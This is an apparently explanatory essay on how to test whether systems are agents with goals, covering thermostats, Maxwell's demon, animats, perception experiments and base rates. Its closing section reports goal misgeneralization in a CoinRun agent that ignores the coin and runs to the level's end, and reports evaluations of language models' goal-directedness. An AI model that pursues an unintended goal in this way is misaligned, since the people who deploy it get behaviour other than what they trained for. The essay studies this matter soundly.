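Since an agent must have all four properties, they conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

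### Is agency like velocity?

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second moves at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. This doesn't make velocity a matter of opinion, because once we choose the frame, the answer no longer depends on us, and we can convert an answer from one frame to another. Some facts, such as whether the passenger reaches the dining car, are the same in every frame.

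The arguments about the boundary and the source of action seem to show that a verdict about agency depends on which system and variable the tester chooses. Once those are chosen, the tester doesn't decide whether the room cools by 10 degrees or by half a degree. However, no general rule converts a verdict for one choice into a verdict for another. For example, knowing that a house controls its temperature does not tell the tester which parts do the controlling. Finding that out takes another experiment, such as disconnecting the sensor.

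The arguments about goals and adaptation are partly about where to draw a line. Whether a hill counts as a mountain depends on how high we think a mountain has to be, but the hill is the same height wherever we draw the line. Similarly, people can agree on how a thermostat responds to temperature and disagree only about whether to call the response "adaptive". The definition of a goal used here also lets a tester rule out the rock's more fanciful goal, because a rock painted to look like a loaf of bread does nothing to stop looking like one.

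Abel and colleagues could reply that this definition is itself part of a frame. That is true, but any measurement that relies on a definition is frame-dependent in the same way, so the conclusion is not specific to agency. They also seem to go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. In their discussion, they suggest that predictive power might be a defensible principle for choosing one. If one frame leads to better predictions than another, the tester has a reason to prefer it.

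In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that frame-dependence would make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They would instead classify a system by how it processes information. A Class I system reacts only to its present input, a Class II system also has a memory but follows fixed rules, and a Class III system changes its own rules as a result of its activity. Being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

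This approach helps to find out what a system can do, but it still needs a frame. Kagan and colleagues list "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II. These are usually two names for the same thing, though they may have different designs in mind. A thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has a simple memory, because its output at 20 degrees depends on what it was already doing. If the system's boundary includes a family who learn to adjust the dial, the system changes its own rules and belongs in Class III.

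### One material, several computations

In Levin's view, an estimate of a system's intelligence reflects the observer's limitations as much as the system itself. A low estimate can be the observer's fault, which is a reason to have a second observer assess the same system. If an observer finds no goals in anything, even in animals whose behaviour others can predict by attributing goals to them, the fault is probably the observer's.

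Success in detecting agency is better evidence than failure to detect it. An observer who can repeatedly predict how a system will get round new obstacles has found a real pattern in its behaviour, even if ten other observers missed it.

Bongard and Levin apply a similar idea to computation. Bongard showed that a material made of only 30 parts can compute two logical functions, AND and XOR, in the same place at the same time. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, while XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. The inputs are vibrations, and the two results appear at different frequencies. Whether an observer would say that the material computes AND or XOR therefore depends on which frequency they listen to.

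Someone who listened at both frequencies could say that the material adds. If both inputs are 1, AND gives 1 and XOR gives 0, which together make "10", or 2 in binary. If only one input is 1, the results are 0 and 1, which make 1. All three descriptions (AND, XOR and addition) are correct. But an observer who thought that the first frequency carried OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1, would be wrong, and a trial with a single 1 would show it. So several descriptions of the same material can be correct without every description being correct.

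In Bongard and Levin's view, parts of the system can also be observers. Cells use the same ion channels to maintain themselves and to form the larger electrical circuits that guide the body's growth. Each part uses what its neighbours do in its own way, and Bongard and Levin judge that use by whether it gives an adaptive advantage. A tester who asks which goal an ion channel serves may therefore find two correct answers, one for the cell and one for the tissue.

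### A gas that seems to want to shrink

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behaviour as a process that leads from many possible starting states to a few final ones, as when a football that could start anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. Such a process lowers the system's entropy. Samengo argues that, conversely, an observer can attribute a goal to any system whose entropy falls.

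The laws of physics are reversible, however, so information about the starting state cannot disappear. It must move to something the observer has left out. For Samengo, a goal therefore appears only when the observer draws a boundary that excludes the place where the information went.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A gas fills two chambers joined by a small door. A demon watches the molecules and opens the door only for those moving from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. Suppose there are 100 molecules, and we record only which chamber each one is in. At first there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely arrangements, and at the end there is only one, so the entropy of the gas has fallen by 100 bits. The demon's memory was blank at the start and must now hold at least 100 bits.

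An observer who looks only at the gas can say that it "wants" to shrink. If the observer includes the demon and its memory, the total entropy has not fallen, and by Samengo's account there is no goal. She concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs, which observers create because they simplify predicting the world. For example, saying that a dog wants to bury a bone is much easier than following everything that happens in its brain.

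Concise descriptions can also fail. Samengo imagines that the demon takes weekends off. The gas then stops behaving as if it wanted to shrink, and the observer must either accept more errors or distinguish weekdays from weekends. This example counts against the stronger version of her conclusion, that the goal exists only in the observer's mind. If that were true, the gas's behavior could not show that the observer was mistaken. Samengo herself credits both observers and the world.

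Falling entropy is also an unreliable sign of a goal. A cup of coffee ends up at room temperature whether it started hot or iced, but it isn't trying to get there. A dealer who shuffles a pack of cards does have a goal, although the order of the cards becomes less predictable. Perturbing the system is a better test in the demon's case too. If a tester pumped some of the gas back to the right, the demon would return it to the left, and the result would be the same with the boundary around both the gas and the demon. If the tester blindfolded the demon, so that it opened the door at random, the gas would spread out again, so the goal belongs to a system that includes the demon, and not to the gas.

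*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises another objection to giving observers this role. If a system needs an outside agent to separate it from its surroundings, then that agent needs another, and so on without end. This is a serious problem for the view that observers create agents. Samengo admits that her account is unfinished for the self, which is both observer and observed. The objection does not affect the milder view that observers choose which system to ask about but do not determine whether it is an agent.

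### Goals for the system itself

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that a goal that exists only in an observer's description is not really the system's own. Her example is 50 simulations of evolution, each starting with a separate population of "animats", simple simulated creatures in a world of 16 by 36 squares. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat could move one square left or right at each step. Animats scored by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3.

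An animat's brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, each either on or off. The brains began with no connections and changed through mutation. Animats with higher scores were more likely to reproduce. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 experiments had produced animats that never made a mistake.

Six of the 13 had brains with feedback, in which some elements affected one another in both directions. The other seven had *feedforward* brains, in which signals travelled only from the sensors towards the motors. An observer could say that all 13 try to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and would then predict perfectly which blocks they catch.

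Albantakis asks whether this goal means anything to the animat. One approach is to measure how much an investigator can learn about a block's size and direction from the state of the animat's brain, beyond what its sensors currently show. In a similar task, larger brains with ten inner elements scored about 0.6 bits on such a measure. But the investigator chooses which features of the world to look for, and a high score doesn't show that the animat uses this information.

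She therefore turns to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how far a system's parts form a whole. The investigator puts the system into every possible state and records how the state of each part limits what the system could have done just before and what it could do next. The investigator then divides the system in every possible way and finds the division that loses the least of this information. The amount lost is called Φ (phi). A feedforward brain has a Φ of zero because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. In one of the brains with feedback, two inner elements act on each other, so together they have a Φ above zero.

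Albantakis argues that a goal can matter to a system only if there is a single system for it to matter to. The border around the two linked elements follows from their own causes and effects, whereas the feedforward brain is only a series of switches, and an observer chooses any border around it. Both kinds of animat do the task perfectly, so she concludes that behaviour that looks goal-directed is not enough to establish agency, and that we need to know what a system *is* rather than what it *does*.

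Much of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". By the definition used here, both kinds of animat probably have one, because a tester who pushed an animat sideways early enough would expect it to move back under a small block. Whether catching the block means anything to the animat is closer to the question of experience, which perturbation tests do not address. Albantakis does not claim that the animats with feedback have goals of their own either, which she thinks would require an enormous number of mechanisms.

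As a test for goals in the more modest sense, Φ has two drawbacks. First, in the animat that Albantakis describes, only the two inner elements form a whole, and they cannot catch a block without the sensors and motors. Second, Φ leaves out feedback that passes through the world, which even the feedforward animats have. When one of them moves, the block is over a different part of it, and this changes what its sensors detect. A thermostat's signals likewise run from sensor to heater and return through the air. If the investigator counted the air as an element, the thermostat would be part of a loop and its Φ could rise above zero. Albantakis could answer that the theory picks the border with the highest Φ of all possible borders, so the observer does not choose it. But somebody still has to list the elements, which is much harder for a living tissue than for an animat's eight-element brain.

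Integration may still be a useful clue to how a system achieves its goals. The animats evolved more integrated brains when the task was harder, with blocks of sizes 3 and 6 to catch and 4 and 5 to avoid. Albantakis explains that a feedforward brain could in principle do any task with enough elements, but an integrated brain can do it with fewer.

### Patterns that win bets

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes a position between these two. An observer chooses a description, but the description can succeed or fail in ways that anyone can check. His simplest example is a picture of 900 black or white dots, arranged in bars with some random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett says the pattern is real if any shorter description of the data exists, whether or not anyone has discovered it.

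The bars can be real even with many errors. If a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, specifying which ones takes about 900 × h(0.25), or 730 bits, where h is the function used for the heating controllers. Describing the bars takes only a few more bits, so the total is still well below 900. If half the dots are wrong, h is 1 and describing the bars saves no bits.

Observers differ in which patterns they can detect. Dennett notes that expert chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while beginners find both equally hard. The beginners miss a pattern that is there on the board. Better physical prediction does not always reveal such patterns. In a passage from *The intentional stance*, Martians predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. If they do not realise that many other movements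 would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

Which pattern is worth using depends on the observer's purposes, how long each prediction takes and how much a mistake matters. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and makes many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Suppose a correct bet wins a pound and a wrong one loses a pound. If Jones is right two times out of three, he makes an average of 33 pence a bet. Brown is right 95% of the time and averages 90 pence. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones earns slightly more. Brown's pattern would be the better choice if a single mistake had very serious consequences.

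Both observers win money by betting on the patterns they see, which astrologers can't do. Dennett remarks that people have got rich from astrological patterns only by selling them. *Agents Without Agency* treats agency as a determination that emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer. This is plausible for accountability, since a court can decide to hold a company responsible for its actions, but a court's decision doesn't determine whether a cold room will warm up again.

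Dennett accepts that observers sometimes have a real choice between interpretations. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because rival interpretations can make different predictions. Two observers, Brown and Jones, might both predict Ella's behavior well over many years and still disagree about some of her most important decisions. Each would treat their own mistakes as noise, and there might be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. The interpretation depends on the observer more strongly than velocity does, because no conversion would make the two accounts agree.

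Such a tie is possible, but a tester should not assume one too early. Each disagreement between Brown and Jones lets the tester compare their predictions, and over many trials one of them will often do better. *Brainchildren*, the Bactra Review's review of a book by Dennett, points out that for a whole collection of similar signals there is a method for building the smallest model that predicts as well as the signals allow. The method narrows the observer's choice when the tester can run a system thousands of times, as with a program. It helps less with Ella, who makes her most important decisions only once.

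### Changing the frame on purpose

A tester can check whether the verdict stays the same in several reasonable frames. Before disturbing the heated room, the tester could choose two boundaries (the heating system and the whole house), two places for the thermometer (near the sensor and by the far wall) and two periods (a day and a week). Two thermometers left running for a week would supply most of the data for the eight resulting frames. If the temperature resists the cold in all eight, the verdict does not depend on any one of these choices.

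A frame is reasonable if the system could either pass or fail the test in it. A one-minute frame is too short for testing a heater, because no ordinary heater could warm a room in that time. The tester should also avoid moving the boundary to fit the result. Samengo points out that plants seem to grow partly because we count whatever grows each spring as the plant, but not the dirt left on the ground each autumn. Choosing the frames in advance prevents the tester from moving the boundary in this way by accident.

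A change in the verdict can help to locate the system's goal. The tester can remove parts until the system no longer resists the disturbance. For example, a heated house with thinner walls will still hold its temperature if the heater is powerful enough, but a house without a temperature sensor will not.

An observer comparing the agency of two systems needs to describe both in the same way. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a mathematical account of agents, compares systems only under the same choices of what lies outside the system, what counts as an object, how long to observe and how the system maintains itself. The length of observation matters, for example, because someone who watched a thermostat and a hibernating bear for one day in January might conclude that the thermostat was more of an agent. Watching both for a year would be fairer because it would include the months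 when the bear is active.

Agreement between frames is weaker evidence if they all leave out the same thing. For example, none of the eight frames for the heated room includes humidity, so none would reveal that a system was really controlling humidity. The tester could reduce this risk by asking someone who doubts the verdict to choose some of the frames.

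## False alarms and missed agents

A doubter is a useful check because people automatically see goals in moving things, and often see the wrong goals. This affects even careful testers, because every test begins with a guess, usually one based on watching.

### Triangles, wolves and jumping balls

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film about two and a half minutes long. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. The first 34 students only had to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man fights a rival over a girl, follows her into a room, and breaks down its walls in a rage after she escapes with the rival.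 The one exception wrote almost entirely about geometrical figures, though she once called the large triangle "he".

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people. All but one of them called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and half thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. These two groups reveal less about what people see unprompted, because they were asked what kind of person each shape was.

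Of the first 34 students who watched Heider and Simmel's film, 33 described the moving cardboard shapes as agents. Cardboard has no goals, but these answers were not simply false alarms, because somebody had moved the shapes and the students were partly recovering a plot that the film-makers had put there. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one of them "chases" the disc, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. They wanted to know which movements produce which impressions, not whether the impressions were correct.

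Later experiments have a similar problem. In a well-known test that Uta Frith and Francesca Happé developed in 2000, people decide whether animated shapes are interacting or moving at random, and scientists usually mark the answers against their own labels. The Transmitter's *People’s perceptions of social animations don’t always square with researchers’ labels* describes a study in which even neurotypical viewers disagreed about which animations looked social. Varrier and Finn, in *Seeing social*, therefore analysed what viewers reported seeing instead of marking their answers right or wrong. That is sensible for studying perception, but to count false alarms we need to know which animations really show an interaction.

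In *The psychophysics of chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) programmed one disc, the "wolf", to pursue another, the "sheep", among several that moved independently. They therefore knew which disc was chasing and could test whether viewers found the chase. A wolf with a "chasing subtlety" of zero always headed straight for the sheep, and one with a subtlety of 30 degrees could head up to 30 degrees to either side. Viewers found the chase harder to see as the wolf became less direct, and some wolves could stalk the sheep without appearing to chase it.

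Suppose the sheep is far away and standing still, and the wolf keeps choosing at random among the directions its subtlety allows. If the subtlety is θ radians, the wolf approaches at an average of (sin θ)/θ times its own speed, which is 95% of its speed for a subtlety of 30 degrees and 64% for 90 degrees. Even at 90 degrees, the wolf never moves away from the sheep, but its path is so crooked that an onlooker could easily miss its goal.

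According to *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* (2023), experiments on chasing often use a simple "heat-seeking" rule like this one. Real hunters may use cleverer strategies, such as running to where the prey is about to be. A tester who measured only how directly the hunter headed for the prey's current position would score the cleverer hunter lower.

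Infants also expect directness, but they take obstacles into account. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues repeatedly showed babies an animation of a ball jumping over a barrier to reach a second ball. They then took the barrier away. In one new animation, the ball made the same jump, and in the other, it went straight to the second ball. Babies tend to look longer at what they don't expect. Csibra (2003) explains in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path.

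A control experiment used the same two final animations, but in the earlier ones the barrier stood behind the jumping ball, where it blocked nothing. These babies had no reason to think the ball jumped to get past something, and they did not show the same surprise at the needless jump. So the ball's movement alone was not enough to make them expect the direct path.

In another experiment that Csibra describes, a large ball followed a small one. The small ball went through a narrow gap, the large one took a detour round it, and both left the screen before the large ball could catch the small one. When the gap was wide enough for both balls, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. They also looked longer if the small ball stopped and the large one went past it. In *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, Wagner and Carey (2005) report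 a replication with equal amounts of movement in the two endings. Babies who first saw the balls move without a chase showed no preference for either ending.

Expectations of efficiency can also distort what adults report. In the task described by McDonough et al. (2025), people glimpse part of an action and indicate where the movement ended. Their answers are shifted slightly from the real endpoint in the direction they expected the action to take. McDonough and Bach (2023), in *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, replicated this kind of bias for efficient actions in an online experiment. A tester should therefore measure positions from a recording rather than rely on an onlooker's memory.

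### The knot and the kangaroos

In these experiments, the goal was fairly easy to see once a viewer suspected there was one. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) tested people on a real goal that is harder to see. Its 32-second video shows two people holding pens against a whiteboard. Each pen is inside one loop of a rubber band knotted in the middle. The demonstrator, on the right, moves his pen about, and the volunteer on the left has secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot. Viewers had to guess those instructions.

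In the first study, none of the 102 or 104 visitors to a university open day (the paper gives both numbers) correctly guessed what the volunteer had to do. Many thought he had to draw something, such as a horse, a map of Crete or two boxing kangaroos. Others thought he had to copy the demonstrator or do the opposite. Willett and colleagues call this failure *control blindness*.

The second study was online, and the introduction to its video mentioned the knot. Of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before, 26 (13%) gave the right answer. Willett and colleagues then presented the correct answer to everyone as one possible explanation and let them watch the video again. Of the 203, 68% rated that explanation 4 or 5 out of 5 for likelihood, so nearly a third remained unconvinced.

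The third study tested whether people failed because they were watching the wrong thing. Willett and colleagues told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of the first group and four of the second guessed correctly, and the other 70 people were wrong. Willett and colleagues conclude that directing attention to the knot did not help. However, the knot group rated how much of the time they had watched each object, from 0 (none) to 10 (all), and averaged only 4.8 for the knot and 4.3 for the pen. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

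The geometry explains why the side effect was so convincing. In Willett and colleagues' model, k = v + d, where v, d and k are the positions of the volunteer's pen, the demonstrator's pen and the knot, measured from the dot. Keeping the knot over the dot means keeping k at zero, so v must equal −d. The volunteer's pen therefore traces the demonstrator's path rotated by 180 degrees, whatever that path is. The drawing is large and keeps changing, while successful control keeps the knot almost still, so a viewer who looks for the goal in what is moving will look at the pen.

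Willett and colleagues checked this with a computer model that sensed only the knot's horizontal and vertical distance from the dot and moved its pen to reduce that distance. The model's pen followed the volunteer's path with an average error of about 3% of its range. The model drew the kangaroos without any instruction to draw and without sensing the demonstrator's pen.

This shows that controlling the knot is enough to produce the drawing, but a model that did the opposite of the demonstrator would have drawn nearly the same thing. Willett and colleagues could tell the difference because they knew the instructions, whereas their viewers had only the video. A tester in the room could hide the demonstrator's pen behind a screen. A volunteer copying its movements in reverse would have to stop, but one watching the knot could carry on.

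The pens and whiteboard may also have made drawing seem the obvious answer. Willett and colleagues reply that most people were wrong in two earlier studies that used different tracking tasks and let participants choose from a list. The viewers were right that the volunteer had a goal, but they made both kinds of error in identifying it, crediting him with a drawing he did not intend and overlooking the knot.

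### An over-sensitive detector?

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that evolution made people too ready to detect agents. Mistaking the wind in the grass for a lion wastes a little time, but someone who misses a real lion may die. If missing a lion is 100 times as bad as running from nothing, running is the better choice whenever the probability of a lion is above 1/101, or about 1%. Most of those runs will be false alarms. Barrett called the supposed mechanism the "hyperactive agency detection device", and both men have used the idea to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

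The calculation about the harm from each kind of error is sound, but it concerns when to run, not what to believe. A person can run from rustling grass while thinking it is probably only the wind, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Evolution could therefore have made people cautious without making them see agents that are not there.

The responses of Heider and Simmel's students seem to support the proposal, and Willett and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to judge unintentional behaviour as intentional. But the responses of the babies who saw the barrier behind the ball are evidence against a detector that responds to any lively movement. Beier and Carey (2013) also found that infants' detection of agents depends on context. Their results suggest that infants use one mechanism for things that respond to them and another for things that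 respond to somebody else. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features influence whether people see moving shapes as social, and that this influence varies between people but is stable within each person. A single over-sensitive device does not explain these differences very well.

Over-sensitivity also doesn't explain why people miss stalking wolves and controlled knots. People seem quick to see goals in some patterns, such as direct approach and chasing, and slow to see them in others. If so, a general warning against false alarms would be poor advice, because an observer who too readily attributes goals to a triangle may still miss an agent that doesn't move in a familiar way.

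### What people miss

Some systems act too slowly for an observer to notice. A houseplant on a windowsill bends towards the light, but a visitor who looks at it for a minute won't see it move. If the owner turns the pot round, the stems will bend back towards the window over the next day or so. A sped-up film would make this easier to see, but it could also make drifting clouds look purposeful. The film is therefore useful for suggesting a goal, which an observer can then test by turning the pot.

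Size can hide a goal in the same way. Nobody watching a single bacterium through a microscope would notice the slight bias that Lee and McShea measured in *E. coli*.

Levin is most concerned about goals in spaces other than the physical space we move in. A "space" here is the set of all states a system could be in, with one dimension for each variable. The possible shapes of a face form one such space, and the possible activity levels of a cell's genes form another. A system can move a long way through one of these spaces without changing its position in the room.

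Doctors already use a perturbation test in a space of this kind. In a glucose tolerance test, a patient drinks a measured amount of sugar, and a nurse takes blood samples over the next two hours or so. An onlooker sees someone sitting still in a chair, but the samples from a healthy patient show the blood sugar rising and then falling as the body corrects it.

An observer may also lose track of a system whose body changes. Levin cites experiments in which moths kept memories from the caterpillar stage although metamorphosis had drastically rebuilt their brains, and in which pieces of trained flatworms grew new brains and retained what the worms had learned. A tester who assumed that the learner disappeared with its old brain would not think to test the moth or the regrown worm.

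### Morgan's Canon and its cost

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed his Canon, the rule that an animal should not be credited with a higher mental capacity when a lower one is enough to explain its behaviour. His terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony discover the trick by accident and gradually get better at it, but to a passer-by it looked as if Tony understood the latch.

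The best argument for the Canon is that people easily accept the more impressive explanation and stop looking for others. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst took a lower explanation seriously enough to test it, and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. Hans had been responding to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when his taps reached the right number.

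Levin's best argument that underestimating a system also does harm is a comparison with Newton, who used one force to explain both falling objects on Earth and the motion of the moon. Giving that force two names would have hidden the fact that the same law covered both. Levin therefore objects to putting "knows" in quotation marks when describing a simple system, as if an animal's knowledge were a different kind of thing. Bongard and Levin argue that sharp divisions between subjects hide such connections, and their example is the use of methods from cognitive neuroscience to study how cells build a body.

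Misses are also worrying because they are hard to correct. If biologists wrongly believe that a tissue can learn, somebody will try to train it and fail, but perhaps nobody will try if they wrongly believe that it can't.

The Canon still allows people to try, because it is a rule about which explanation to accept. Morgan later added that it allows a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher capacity. A lower explanation can also lead to further research. Gergely and colleagues first described the babies in their study as taking Dennett's intentional stance. Csibra, one of those colleagues, later argued that babies could connect an action with a goal without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. This more modest account led to the new prediction that babies could infer a goal they never saw the ball reach, and the chasing experiment confirmed it.

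Testers can follow both Morgan and Levin by testing for a wide range of goals but accepting one only on strong evidence. They should also know which error they are more likely to make. People tend to jump to the higher explanation when they watch horses or moving triangles, so Morgan's Canon is most useful there. Levin's warning is most useful for cells and tissues, where most people would never consider that explanation.

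### A thousand candidates

Guessing readily that systems are agents can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems, of which 20 are agents, and the test flags 90% of the agents and 10% of the other systems. It then flags 18 agents and 98 non-agents, so only about 16% of the 116 flagged systems are agents.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that a system is an agent start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A positive result is nine times as likely from an agent as from anything else, so the odds rise to 9 to 49. If half of the 1,000 systems had been agents, 90% of the flagged ones would have been agents too. The reliability of a positive result therefore depends on both the test and the *base rate*, the proportion of agents among the candidates.

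A negative result is much more reliable here, because only two of the 884 systems that the test clears are agents. The laboratory can therefore screen every system with a quick test and give a second test only to the 116 that are flagged. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it should flag about 16 agents and 10 other systems, so 62% of the systems flagged twice would be agents. Repeating the first test would not help if it gave the same wrong results each time. For example, a tester who forgot about gravity would mistake a ball in a bowl for an agent however often they pushed it.

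In practice the laboratory would have trouble establishing that 20 of the 1,000 systems are agents. Bongard and Levin deny that there is a clean line between "just physics" and a thinking human being, since an egg cell becomes a person gradually. If agency is a matter of degree, the number of agents depends on where we draw the line. Perhaps 200 of the systems restore some variable by their own action, but only 20 can find a new way to do it when the old one fails. If we counted all 200 as agents and the error rates stayed the same, 180 of the 260 flagged systems would be agents, or 69% instead of 16%. The error rates would probably change too, because a false alarm under the stricter standard may be a correct detection under the lower one.

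The choice of frame also affects the number of candidates. Adding 9,000 rocks to a list of 1,000 candidates would lower the base rate of agents from 2% to 0.2% without providing any information about the original 1,000.

The laboratory could avoid some of this trouble by asking a narrower question than how many of the systems are agents. It could ask how many at least halve the effect of a disturbance to some chosen variable, which takes a loop gain of 1 or more. It could then measure a random sample thoroughly and use the proportion that pass as its base rate. Reporting each system's loop gain would be better still, because readers who use different thresholds could all use the result.

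### Finding the error

A base rate helps a tester decide how much to trust a result, but it doesn't help identify what went wrong in a particular case. The table lists five common errors, with the signs of each and a perturbation that could expose it.

| Error | How it shows | Next perturbation to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable (false alarm for one goal, miss for another) | The system resists some disturbances to the suspected variable but ignores others of the same size. | Change the suspected variable while holding its closest rival steady, then do the reverse. |
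| Passive equilibrium (false alarm) | Known forces outside the system fully explain the resistance, or it continues when the system can no longer sense the variable. | Block the sensor and disturb the variable again. If there is no separate sensor, cut off the power. |
| Side effect (false alarm, often with a miss) | The supposed goal changes whenever the disturbance does, while something less noticeable stays steady. | Disturb the steady quantity directly, or change how the system's actions affect it. |
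| Disturbance too weak (miss) | The variable changes no more than it does when left alone, so there is no resistance to measure. | Increase the disturbance until its unopposed effect would stand out, but keep it within the system's power to correct. |
| Wrong timescale (usually a miss) | The variable is still moving back when the measurements stop, or has already recovered before they start. | Apply a steady disturbance, measure more often at first, and keep measuring until the variable settles. |

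## Testing AI agents for goals

Testers can easily pick the wrong variable with an AI agent, because its training may reward two goals equally while its designers think of only one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

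Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. As with the robot in the corridor, the two goals had led to the same success in every earlier trial, so even a perfect training score could not have shown which one the agent had learned. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

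An agent that runs to the right could be trying to reach the wall or to go as far right as possible. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. A tester who looked only at that part would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

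The agent could still pick up a coin that happened to be in its way, so to tell whether it was looking for the coin, we need to compare its success rate with that of an agent that doesn't care about the coin. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

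The agent's goal also depended on small details of its training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

### Ability and willingness

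CoinRun was an easy case because the agent could clearly reach the coin. Usually, when an agent fails, the tester has to ask whether it lacks the goal or the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tried to separate the two in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal.

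One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks in a simulated world. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically wrong by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 readings is typically wrong by 0.2 cm. A model trying to build the tallest tower should therefore measure each block several times.

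To find out how well a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues gave it the separate task of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. This gave them the height that the model should reach if it used its full ability. They also calculated the height from choosing blocks at random. The score is

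goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

If random choice gives an average of 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 17 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm, the model's score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The formula has the same form as Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, except that the top of the scale is the best this model could do rather than perfect performance. A model that measures badly can still get the maximum score of 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow.

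In another task, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them between two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with text from Wikipedia. A combined task added the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Several got perfect scores for dividing the blocks, but most fell short when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and scored close enough to 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks that they may have been fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task.

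The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. This ranking differed from their ranking by ability. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which tower to build.

However, the method assumes that a model tries harder on the small tasks than on the large one. If a model measured each block only once in both kinds of task, its estimated ability would be low, and it could get a perfect score for goal-directedness with very little effort. The score also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. A low score could therefore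 come from a competing goal rather than from weak pursuit of goals in general.

### A useless key and a map inside the model

A more recent study examined both a model's behaviour and its internal representations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text descriptions of square grids with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to familiar layouts.

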